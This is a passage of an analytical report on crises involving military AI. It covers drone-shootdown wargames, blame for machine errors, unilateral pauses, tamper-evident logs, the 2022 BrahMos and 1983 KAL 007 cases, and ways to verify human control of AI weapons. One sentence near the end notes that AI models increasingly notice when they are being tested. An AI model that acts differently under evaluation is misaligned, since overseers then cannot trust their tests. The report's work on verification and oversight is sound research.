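Seven teams is a very small sample, but the split is unlikely to be chance. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the probability that the three teams that chose strikes would be exactly the three with a dead crew is one in 35, or about 3 per cent. In a survey of 158 American officers, respondents also favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

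Real events have followed a similar pattern. Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a Russian jet the following month. But all the wargame players were on the American side and could not see how Katunia would react to their restraint. Lin-Greenberg notes that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response and rivals may shoot down more drones if they expect to get away with it.

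Drones may also make confrontations more common. If they halved the chance that each incident escalated but tripled the number of incidents, escalation would become 50 per cent more common. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg has since described a moral hazard in which leaders take more risks when their own people are not in danger. *Do Robots Lure Us to War* (2026), a RAND dissertation, models two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It similarly finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost and increasing the political benefits of fighting.

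### When a machine is to blame

The drone games concern attacks on machines, but people may be less forgiving when a machine is the attacker than when a person is. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, surveyed American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon kills American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

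Civilian experiments have produced similar results. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes scenarios in which either a person or a machine was responsible, such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave. People judged machines more harshly for accidents, especially those that caused physical harm, possibly because they know how easily they make mistakes themselves but expect a machine to work. In a military case, people may also blame the government that chose to deploy the machine.

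This suggests that a state may not calm a crisis by saying that its software malfunctioned, because a rival that believes the explanation may still want to retaliate. Grounding every weapon that runs the software would at least reduce the rival's fear of another failure. Researchers could test this by repeating the survey with two versions, one in which the state responsible immediately grounds its weapons and one in which it only apologises.

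The experts were also less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. Officials may therefore hesitate more before retaliating on the advice of software, which could give them time to check the report.

### Should one side pause alone?

The table gives illustrative expected losses for a state in a crisis, including the risk of accidental war and the risk of losing a battle.

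| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses, secure forces | 5 | 25 |
| State pauses, exposed forces | 5 | 50 |
| State continues | 10 | 30 |

The state does better by pausing if its forces are secure, whatever the rival does. If its forces are exposed, it does better by pausing only when it is more than 80 per cent confident that the rival will pause too. But if the state could exploit the rival's pause, for example by seizing an island, its loss from continuing might be only 2 instead of 10. A state with exposed forces would then do better by continuing, even if it completely trusted the rival to pause.

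President Kennedy risked a unilateral pause during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 aircraft without authorisation from Moscow, killing its pilot. American officials had planned to respond to such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible. Kennedy held back, but said that the United States should destroy the sites if they fired on more aircraft. The next day, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. Kennedy could wait because American forces around Cuba would be just as able to strike a day later. He made the decision without first establishing whether Moscow had authorised the attack.

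A mutual pause is safer for both sides but harder to arrange, since each may want the other to stop first. They could start with a short pause covering a few weapons in one area, and extend it only if both comply. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), Schelling argued that cooperating with an enemy against surprise attack can improve a country's own military position. Officers might therefore support a mutual pause for purely military reasons.

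### Making a pause visible

A rival cannot see that software has stopped, so the pausing state has to do something the rival can observe, such as landing its drones, turning its ships away or ceasing to jam radio signals. The rival would notice the end of jamming almost immediately, but might have to wait hours for a satellite image of drones on the ground. It might also think the drones had landed to rearm. Governments could reduce such misunderstandings by agreeing before a crisis on what a pause would look like, and by announcing one over a hotline when it begins.

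One-sided military restraint has been reciprocated before. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would take its nuclear bombers off alert and put their weapons into storage. Eight days later, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures. Neither side took much risk, since the Cold War was almost over and both still had missiles that could retaliate. Bush's step was also more convincing than a promise because reloading the bombers would have taken time.

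A military could apply the same idea to AI by withdrawing the weapons it would need for an attack while leaving its defences running. For example, it could move strike drones out of range of the rival's territory but keep its ships' missile defences on. The rival would then have less to fear and little to gain by attacking. The state should also promise several hours' notice before resuming operations instead of setting a fixed end time, which could encourage the rival to strike just before it.

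## Can records show that an incident was an accident?

Good records can show a government what its own AI system did, but they will rarely convince a rival in time that an attack was an accident. The rival has to believe that nobody altered the records or staged the events in them, and an inquiry may end months after the rival has to decide whether to retaliate. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, the two countries avoided a wider crisis without sharing any records.

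### What investigators would need

Suppose an armed drone patrolling a border destroys a neighbouring state's radar post. The cause could be a faulty camera, a mistake by the AI, a confusing display, or an officer who wanted to start a war. Investigators would need at least six kinds of record to tell these apart.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Whether the camera and navigation data were right |
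| Model version and settings | Whether the same software repeats the mistake |
| The model's output | Whether the AI misidentified the post |
| What the operator saw | Whether the display hid or delayed a warning |
| Who approved what | Whether anyone ordered this particular attack |
| Time of each event | Whether approval came before firing, and how long the operator had |

The model version is easy to overlook. If investigators have the exact model, settings and inputs, they can run the software again and check whether it produces the recorded output. For a language model, they would need the whole prompt, any documents it retrieved and the random numbers it used to choose its words. They cannot run this test if the supplier has updated the model without keeping a copy of the old version.

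A log needs separate entries for the model's output and what the operator's screen showed, because the operator may never see what the system recorded. Without the altitude data stored aboard the USS Vincennes, for example, investigators might have blamed the radar for the crew's mistake.

### Making changes visible

After an incident, a government may be tempted to edit its records. A hash function makes such edits detectable by turning any amount of data into a short code, often 256 bits long. The same data always give the same code, but changing even one bit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share a code.

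In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Suppose the drone's log has five entries: the camera image, the model's identification, the operator's display, the approval and the firing. A week later, the government changes the second entry from "rocket launcher, 55 per cent" to "rocket launcher, 95 per cent". This changes the second hash and every later one, so anyone who already holds the original fifth hash can see that the log has changed. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* says this makes it very difficult to "rewrite history".

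The method fails if the government holds the only copy of the hashes, because it can quickly recalculate the whole chain. It has to deposit them frequently with somebody else. If it deposits one every midnight and the incident happens at noon, it has 12 hours to invent a different record. A deposit every minute would leave it at most a minute. Sending deposits on a fixed schedule, even when nothing is happening, would also avoid revealing how busy the force is.

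In a simple chain, a rival checking the second entry against the fifth hash would also need to see the third, fourth and fifth entries, which may be secret. A Merkle tree avoids this. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains how it works in public logs, such as those that record websites' security certificates. With 1,024 entries, the logger hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get 512 new hashes, then 256, and so on. After ten rounds of pairing, one hash is left, called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

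To disclose one entry, the government gives its rival the entry and ten hashes, one from each level below the root. The rival hashes the entry, combines the result with the first of the ten hashes and hashes the pair, then does the same with each of the other nine in turn. If the final result matches the root deposited earlier, the entry is genuine. The other 1,023 entries stay secret. A log of about a million entries would need only 20 hashes.

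Short entries need extra protection because they are easy to guess. If a hidden entry can only be "approved" or "rejected", the rival can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach developed a tree of this kind for cases where nobody trusts the organisation keeping the log. Auditors can require the organisation at any time to prove that an entry is still there and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. Their system could record more than 1,750 events a second, so it should be fast enough to log approvals and firings. But they point out that it protects only events logged before the logger turns dishonest.

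### The glass box

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed using hashes to enforce a ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Their plan was to check after an attack that a person had ordered it. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for such a ban. They argued that inspecting the weapons' software would not work, because a software switch could make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous and governments would not let inspectors search for one.

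The state would keep the full record of each attack: what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A "glass box" on the control console, so called because its design would be public, would store only a hash of that record and the time of the command. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes on regular visits.

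A second glass box, on the weapon, would record when the weapon fired and receive the hash and time from the console. If the command came before the firing and its hash appears in both boxes, the order probably came from that console. After a suspicious attack, the organisation could ask for the full record and check it against the hash. The state could choose which details to reveal.

The proposal asks states to reveal very little. Anyone who stole the organisation's database could see when and how often a state had used its weapons, because the database stores times with the hashes. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore slightly too optimistic when they write that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish".

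The boxes are less useful for proving an accident. The list of things to record leaves out the model version, so investigators might confirm that an officer approved a strike without learning why the software had classified the target as hostile. The boxes are also designed to prove that a person gave an order, while a state whose weapon has malfunctioned wants to prove that nobody did. If a drone fired without a command, its box would have no matching hash from the console, but the hash would also be missing if the state had secretly switched the drone to autonomous mode.

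Gubrud and Altmann later argued in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that such records, combined with inspections and national intelligence, would deter violations. That seems plausible for a state that would have to cheat in hundreds of attacks, but less so for a state staging one accident, because it needs to prepare only one false record.

### False, incomplete and staged records

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed a record since it was sealed, but the record may have been false from the start. If somebody fed the drone false satellite-navigation signals, the log will contain false positions. It may also leave out the most important event, such as an order given by telephone, so it cannot prove that nobody ordered the attack. Even to show that the log contains no such order, a state would have to open every entry from the period when someone could have given one,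 or use zero-knowledge methods, which can prove a statement about data without revealing the data.

A government could also stage an accident by loading the wrong coordinates and letting an unsuspecting operator approve the strike, and every entry in the log would still be genuine.

The harder a record is to fake, the more it should change a rival's mind. Suppose a real accident produces a convincing log 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the probability a rival should assign to an accident after seeing such a log.

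| Rival's initial belief in an accident | A staged accident produces an equally convincing log 60% of the time | It does so 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 10% | 14% | 67% |

An easily faked log provides little evidence that a strike was an accident. Separate recorders on the console and the weapon, independent sensors and frequent deposits of log data would all make an accident harder to stage, because more people would have to take part in the deception and more devices would have to be tampered with. But in a severe crisis, a rival that already expected an attack would still see a one in three chance that the strike was deliberate, even with a very good log.

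Investigators also need weeks to recover damaged equipment, rerun software and interview crews, while leaders may have only minutes or hours to decide on a response. A state could shorten part of the process by sending its rival the root of every relevant log within minutes of the incident, then opening entries as the inquiry went on. The rival would know that the government had locked its records before it had time to agree on a story, but the rival's leaders would still have to decide on a response without knowing what the records contained.

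### India's missile in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force detected a fast-moving object over northern India. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022), the object crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near the town of Mian Channu after less than seven minutes in the air. It was very likely a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It carried no warhead and injured nobody.

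India made no public statement for two days, and Pakistani officials said it had not used the military hotline. Political scientist Christopher Clary points out in *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, published in War on the Rocks, that a 1991 agreement required India to investigate any accidental violation of Pakistani airspace and report the results "without delay". India may have hoped Pakistan would not notice, or may not have known where the missile had gone.

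Pakistan's military told reporters about the missile on 10 March, and India admitted the next day that it had fired it accidentally (The Wire, *India Expresses Deep Regret Over Accidental Firing of Missile at Pakistan*, 2022). India's defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and ordered an inquiry. On 12 March Pakistan rejected such "simplistic explanations". It said an internal inquiry was not enough because the missile had landed in Pakistan, and it demanded a joint one (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile*, 2022).

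India's explanation changed within days. A newspaper reported that a simulation exercise had gone wrong, and officials began to speak of human error. On 23 August, 167 days after the launch, the air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). Pakistan called the findings "totally unsatisfactory, deficient and inadequate" and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

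The Federation of American Scientists considers human error plausible but notes that India had a financial reason to prefer that explanation. Less than six weeks before the accident, India had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and a technical fault could have put off other buyers. If India had deposited a hash of the launcher's records on 9 March, it could later have shown that nobody had edited them to fit the new explanation.

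India would not have wanted to share the whole log. Indian defence sources suggested that the missile had followed a route programmed for use in a war. A Merkle tree could have let India disclose the maintenance steps and keep the route secret. Pakistan had secrets to protect too, because comparing full records would have shown India how well Pakistan's radars had followed the missile. Pakistan said it had first detected the missile near Sirsa, while Indian officials placed the launch near Ambala, about 175 kilometres away.

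The crisis stayed small mostly because Pakistan could see for itself that the missile was unarmed and had damaged some property but killed nobody. A single unarmed missile made little sense as an attack. Clary cites reports that Pakistan considered retaliating, and perhaps prepared to, until it inspected the crash site and found no meaningful damage. At the press conference on 10 March, before India had explained anything, Pakistan's military spokesman called the missile "certainly unarmed" and attributed no intention to India, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*.

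It also helped that relations were fairly calm in 2022, though Pakistan still reportedly put frontline bases on high alert until 14 March. In February 2019, the two air forces had been attacking each other's territory, and India had reportedly threatened missile strikes unless Pakistan returned a captured pilot. If the BrahMos had flown then, or had hit a crowded building, Pakistan might not have waited two days for an explanation. Even in 2022, some commentators doubted that the launch was an accident. The National Interest's *How India’s Misguided Missile Could Have Sparked a Nuclear War* called the timing "suspicious", because Pakistan had detected an Indian submarine near its coast a week earlier.

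### The flight recorders of KAL 007

India never offered to share its records, but the Soviet Union went further and hid records that other countries were openly looking for. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 (KAL 007) after it strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people aboard. The Soviet Union first said only that an intruder had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. It admitted the shootdown on 6 September, after the United States had played the United Nations intercepted recordings of Soviet pilots.

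Using those recordings as evidence revealed how well the United States and Japan could listen to Soviet forces. The Soviets then changed their codes and frequencies, which reportedly made the monitoring 60 per cent less effective.

The Soviet government insisted that the airliner had been on a spying mission. *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (Martynov, 1992), a review of Russian archives, shows that Moscow told its delegates to "categorically reject" any investigation by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Soviet experts would investigate instead and tell ICAO the result.

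In October 1983, Soviet searchers found the airliner's flight recorders. The defence minister and the head of the KGB advised keeping this secret, because Western governments could use the data to argue against the Soviet account. The tapes contained no evidence that the fighter had tried to contact the airliner by radio. Soviet ships kept pretending to search, to mislead the Americans and Japanese. ICAO's report that December included a Soviet statement that nobody had found the recorders.

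The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Hands KAL Data to South Korea, U.S* reported that President Boris Yeltsin released documents about the flight in October 1992 and expressed regret that his country "did not tell the truth". South Korean officials complained that they had received a transcript instead of the recorder itself, according to The Moscow Times' *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data*. The original tapes reached ICAO in January 1993. They showed that the aircraft had held a constant magnetic heading since soon after leaving Alaska, and ICAO found no evidence that the crew knew they were off course. The recorders therefore supported an innocent explanation for the intrusion, but this evidence came more than nine years after the incident, too late to ease the tensions it had caused.

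Hashes alone would not have solved this problem, because they can show that a record was altered but cannot recover one that a state has hidden. A state could deposit an encrypted copy of its records with a neutral organisation and keep the key. It could then no longer destroy the evidence or deny, as the Soviet Union did, that it existed, but it could still refuse to decrypt it. A rival would find the refusal suspicious, though an innocent state might also refuse because the records contain a secret.

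The recorders were also incomplete. Both stopped 104 seconds after the missile exploded, although the aircraft flew for about ten more minutes, and investigators filled the gap with Soviet military communications. A US government lawyer told the victims' families that the Air Force had destroyed tapes from an Alaskan radar station 15 days after the shootdown, then corrected this to 30 hours. The Pentagon said it routinely reused such tapes. A military AI system should therefore preserve its records automatically after any unexpected use of force, before anyone decides whether they matter.

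### Learning at home and convincing a rival

An audit can help a military fix its own systems even if no rival believes the findings. If the drone's log shows that the model misclassifies snow-covered radar posts as rocket launchers, the military can correct every copy of the software. Its investigators can see secret data and take months, and they need to satisfy only their own commanders. The Pentagon's unreleased review of the Minab school strike could improve American targeting even if it persuades no one in Iran.

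Punishment can make it harder to learn from an incident. Operators who expect a log to end their careers may discuss doubtful decisions by telephone to keep them off the record. Civil aviation keeps accident investigations separate from questions of blame partly for this reason. Dismissing three officers also does not explain how they were able to launch the BrahMos during maintenance. Indian defence sources said that somebody would have had to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter launch codes. Clary contrasts the BrahMos launch with a 1985 accident in Germany, in which an American Pershing 2 missile misfired during maintenance but stayed clamped to its launcher. Auditors could usefully examine whether the Indian launcher could have had a similar restraint.

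The dismissals were not strong evidence for Pakistan either, since a government that had ordered the launch could also have sacrificed three officers.

To convince a rival that an incident was an accident, a state needs a small set of facts that it can release within an hour, and both sides need to have agreed beforehand on which facts to include. These could include the time of firing, whether a valid order came first, and which other weapons run the same software. The rival could then look for signs that the state had grounded those weapons.

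## What can a state prove about its human control without exposing its capabilities?

A state can give a rival useful evidence that people control its AI weapons, but no known method proves it. A drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and switching between the two may only require changing a software setting. The most informative evidence, such as the drone's code, would also help an enemy defeat it.

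### The same weapon with different software

Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that even if a military let inspectors read a drone's control software, they could not be sure the drone needs human approval to attack, because the owner could upload a different version after they left. Altmann calls it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself.

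Inspectors of other weapons have often had something physical to measure. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives this example and argues that AI has no comparable test. Autonomy also doesn't require large factories that a satellite could find. Hobbyists have built paintball turrets that choose their own targets, according to *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025).

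A state may claim that a weapon cannot fire without human approval, that a person approved a particular attack, or that this person had enough time and information to refuse. Inspecting the weapon can support the claim about firing, and secure records can support the claim about approval. Almost nothing can show a rival that the operator thought about the decision, and an operator who approves every target after one second would pass most of the checks below.

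### The trade-off between transparency and security

States rarely agree to limit arms races, even though these are expensive for everyone. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, since a state could let its rival inspect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is what else an inspection would reveal. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

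An agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned. Suppose a treaty requires human approval for every attack. A state would gain 10 by secretly breaking it and lose 30 if its rival found out. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 25 per cent, the point at which the expected loss (0.25 × 30) equals the expected gain (0.75 × 10).

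Now suppose that each percentage point of detection also gives the rival military secrets worth 0.5 to it. If the rival values the treaty at 15, it will honour the treaty until detection exceeds 30 per cent, when the secrets become worth more than the treaty. Any level of detection between 25 and 30 per cent then works for both sides. But if each percentage point reveals secrets worth 1, the limit falls to 15 per cent, which is below the 25 per cent minimum, so no level works.

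In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspections reveal nothing of military value beyond whether a state is complying. It is therefore worth looking for ways to prove compliance without revealing other secrets.

AI weapons are hard to verify because the close access inspectors need can also expose military secrets. Software that shows whether a drone waits for approval may also show how it recognises a tank, and therefore how to disguise one. Even the approval process is secret, because a rival that learns approval takes 40 seconds will try to attack in 30. For similar reasons, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. A rule about human approval is narrower, so it may be easier to check without exposing everything else.

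Between the world wars, the great powers faced the same trade-off. Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have revealed its weaknesses, while France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

Iraq's experience in the 1990s shows that secrecy is not proof of guilt. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections although it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman explain that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. A state that refuses to open its drone software may likewise only be protecting the software.

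Better technology does not necessarily ease the trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage. AI that can detect a banned drone unit in satellite images can also find the unit's fuel, spare parts and commanders.

### Promises that are expensive to break

A rival can also judge a promise by what a government stands to lose by making or breaking it. CSET describes four kinds of costly signal, of which tying hands and sinking costs are the easiest to apply to human control. A government ties its hands by making a public commitment that would damage it politically to break. It sinks costs by committing resources at the outset that it cannot recover.

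Suppose a president promises that a person will approve every strike across a border. The promise constrains the president only if somebody is likely to notice a violation. If a discovered violation would do 40 units of damage to the president's reputation but the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the expected damage is only 2 units. Raising the chance to 50 per cent raises the expected damage to 20 units. Verification can therefore make a promise more believable even if it misses half of all violations.

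A state could support its claim of human control by giving up the ability to attack autonomously. For example, it could buy drones that operators steer through fibre-optic cables and that have no processor capable of recognising targets. A state that never wanted autonomy might lose 5 by doing this, while one planning a surprise attack by a swarm might lose 50. If either would gain 30 from being trusted, only the first has a reason to buy the limited drones. Both could issue a press release without giving anything up, so a press release does little to distinguish them.

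But peaceful states may also want autonomy, because it lets a drone keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. If a peaceful state would lose 40 by giving up autonomy, it will refuse too, so its rival should not conclude from the refusal that it is planning an attack.

### What a state could disclose

A state's possible disclosures range from publishing a document to letting foreigners take a weapon apart. It can make most of them without a treaty. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, calls it "demonstrative verification" when a state proves on its own initiative that it is keeping a commitment, using open data and widely available monitoring tools.

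**Published doctrine** is the easiest evidence for a state to offer, and some of it, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, is already public. Kallenborn suggests comparing a government's stated policy with how it organises and trains its forces. An army that pays thousands of drone operators year after year probably intends to use them, whereas one that promises human control but trains few operators deserves suspicion.

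Most official commitments on transparency give outsiders little to check. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a military's own staff understand and audit a system, from external transparency, which lets other states learn about it. Governments have been much more willing to promise internal transparency.

**Legal reviews and testing procedures** contain more detail. Many states check whether new weapons would be lawful, as Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires. *Evaluating human control* (2013), by the campaign group Article 36, proposed making human control part of these reviews and creating a new legal duty to maintain it. A state could publish the questions its reviewers ask without publishing the answers. The questions might include how long operators have to decide and what the weapon does when it loses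 contact.

Test results are more sensitive. An enemy who learns that a drone's software fails in fog knows when to attack, and details of the software's training data could help someone corrupt that data. Marijan expects states to develop their own procedures for recertifying AI systems in new environments, but not to share how they carry them out.

**Incident statistics** would show how the rules work in practice. A military could report once a year how many recommendations its operators received, how many they rejected and how many times a weapon acted without approval. Annual totals would reveal less about current operations than monthly ones. But a state can easily invent the totals, and even accurate ones are hard to interpret. A rejection rate of 1 per cent, for example, could mean that the operators are careless or that the system is excellent.

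**Observed exercises** let a rival see the people and equipment involved. Under the Vienna Document, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange military information and invite each other to observe large exercises. Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* recommends the agreement as a model for transparency about military AI. Altmann also wants states to share photographs and basic data on their remotely controlled weapons.

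Observers could look for behaviour that human operators could not produce. Suppose ten operators control a swarm of 200 drones and need three seconds to redirect each one. Redirecting the whole swarm would take them a minute. If it turns towards new targets within two seconds, software must have redirected it. But Kallenborn notes that drones following preset routes can look coordinated without choosing any targets.

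This test can reveal that a state is using autonomy, but it cannot prove that the state lacks the capability, since the host could switch on human approval for the day. Observers would still learn that the host had enough consoles and trained operators to run its force that way, and how fast the force reacts.

**Joint testing standards** let rivals work on testing methods before either side opens its weapons to inspection. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, suggests standards for sharing information about AI-enabled systems and giving notice of their use. For example, engineers from both countries could take a commercial drone that neither military uses and try to defeat a lock that requires human approval.

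The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the system for verifying the nuclear test ban. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, cites this work as evidence that technical cooperation can come before political agreement, but thinks AI will require much shorter cycles. A further weakness of testing the AI model itself is that evaluation methods are not robust to models that increasingly notice when they are being tested, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns. A separate lock that physically blocks firing avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the model behaves.

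**Third-party inspection** gives outsiders access to the weapons. CSET's *AI Verification* proposes inspecting only the parts of a weapon that AI must not control. If the rule concerns firing, inspectors could examine the firing circuit and leave the navigation system alone. They could also look for AI chips and trace what those chips control. Anti-tamper methods could then help keep the approved software unchanged.

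Investigators can inspect a wrecked drone in a similar way without its owner's consent. Kallenborn considers the lack of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous, and the lack of any way to receive commands strong evidence that it was. But encryption or a self-destruct charge may leave little to examine.

Inspectors could also check past attacks against sealed records of the kind that Gubrud and Altmann proposed. Altmann suggests choosing some of the attacks at random. If a state skipped human approval in 5 per cent of its attacks, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one unapproved attack. If it skipped approval in only 0.1 per cent, the chance would be under 10 per cent. Random checks would therefore be much better at deterring routine violations than at deterring a single surprise attack.

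Marijan does not expect outside bodies to be able to certify military AI in the near term. A legal right to inspect may not help much either. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand inspections of suspicious sites, but no such inspection has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

### Comparing warheads without learning their design

Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on how to prove facts about a weapon without revealing its design. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle 100 warheads. Inspectors want to be sure the warheads aren't fakes, but measurements that could expose a fake would also reveal how a real warhead works.

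*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed verifying warheads with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The paper illustrates this with an example in which Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If the two totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

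The journal *Nature* published a full design as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Neutrons take the place of the marbles, and the buckets become bubble detectors, small tubes in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles. The procedure has five steps:

1. The two sides choose a reference warhead that both accept as real, for example by letting the inspector pick one from a deployed missile.
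2. The host secretly puts bubbles into two sets of detectors. Each detector gets an agreed total minus the number that the reference warhead should add.
3. The inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the warhead under test.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and adds bubbles to the detectors behind it.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the warheads match, every detector shows the agreed total, apart from random noise.

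Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 and the reference warhead lets 3,200 neutrons register at one position. The host puts 1,800 bubbles in that detector beforehand. A genuine warhead brings the count to about 5,000, a total the inspector already knew. A fake that lets 3,500 through brings it to 5,300, an excess of 300, whereas random noise would rarely shift the count by more than about 200.

A host with a fake warhead could prepare one set of detectors to match it, but would be caught if the inspector used that set on the real warhead. The host's chance of escaping detection is one-half in each round and about 3 per cent over five rounds. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, which Glaser and Goldston (2015) presented at Los Alamos, describes simulations in which the method detected the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the total in the test object. Cosmos'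 *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that a team led by Sébastien Philippe later compared real objects in this way.

The method checks the warheads a state presents, but not whether the state has hidden others. It also depends on the reference warhead, and a review by Sandia National Laboratories (2015) warned that the protocol makes that warhead harder to track between inspections. But the reviewers thought choosing equipment at the last minute could be valuable in its own right.

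### Information barriers

An information barrier takes secret measurements but shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The host must be sure the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure the host has not rigged it to show green. Both are difficult with modern electronics, because a chip can contain millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

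One option is to build the verification device without chips. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from about 500 common parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each big enough to X-ray or cut open. The device counts neutrons that arrive within agreed intervals and displays the total on a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal, which could contain secrets. A foil of undisclosed thickness in the neutron beam stops inspectors from working out the warhead's design from the totals.

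In a test, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium (representing a genuine warhead component) from depleted uranium (representing a fake). Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still swap a part during manufacture or shipping, and have not yet worked out how to authenticate the detector, power supply and cables.

### Proving which program is running

For software, the closest equivalent is hardware attestation, in which a chip vouches for the program that a computer has loaded. It works roughly as follows:

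1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. When the computer starts, the chip computes a hash of each program before the program runs.
3. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip uses its secret key to sign the random number together with the hash.
5. The inspector checks the signature with the public key, then compares the hash with that of an approved program.

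The random number stops the owner from replaying an old answer.

An attestation chip can show an inspector which program a computer loaded, but not what the program does. Somebody still has to examine the approved program, which again risks exposing secret code. The weapon may also contain a second computer that the chip does not check. Each side would suspect chips made by the other, and an owner with physical access can attack the chip. In 2025, university researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel server processor using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

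A more promising design would put a small electronic gate between the weapon's main computer and its firing circuit. The gate would let a firing signal through only if it came with a valid code from an operator's console. Inspectors could examine the gate in full while the target-recognition software stayed secret. The gate could use a processor from the 1980s, which other researchers have proposed for warhead inspections because its circuits are coarse enough to inspect.

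The owner might later rewire the weapon to bypass the gate, so inspectors would have to seal the gate and return with little notice to examine weapons chosen at random. The gate also could not detect whether a person or another program had entered the code.

### What carries over from nuclear weapons

The most useful lesson from warhead verification is to let the inspector choose at the last moment which items to check. If a state has put illegal software on 10 of its 100 drones, an inspector who picks 20 at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10. Simple devices that both sides can take apart would also be useful.

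An AI program is easier than a warhead to compare with a reference object, since identical copies of a program have identical hashes, but it is harder to know that the reference is genuine. A warhead on a deployed missile is probably real because a fake would leave the country undefended, while the program on a deployed drone may be only the version that its owner wants inspectors to see. A state may also be able to replace a drone's software by radio an hour after the inspection, but it cannot turn a fake warhead into a real one that way.

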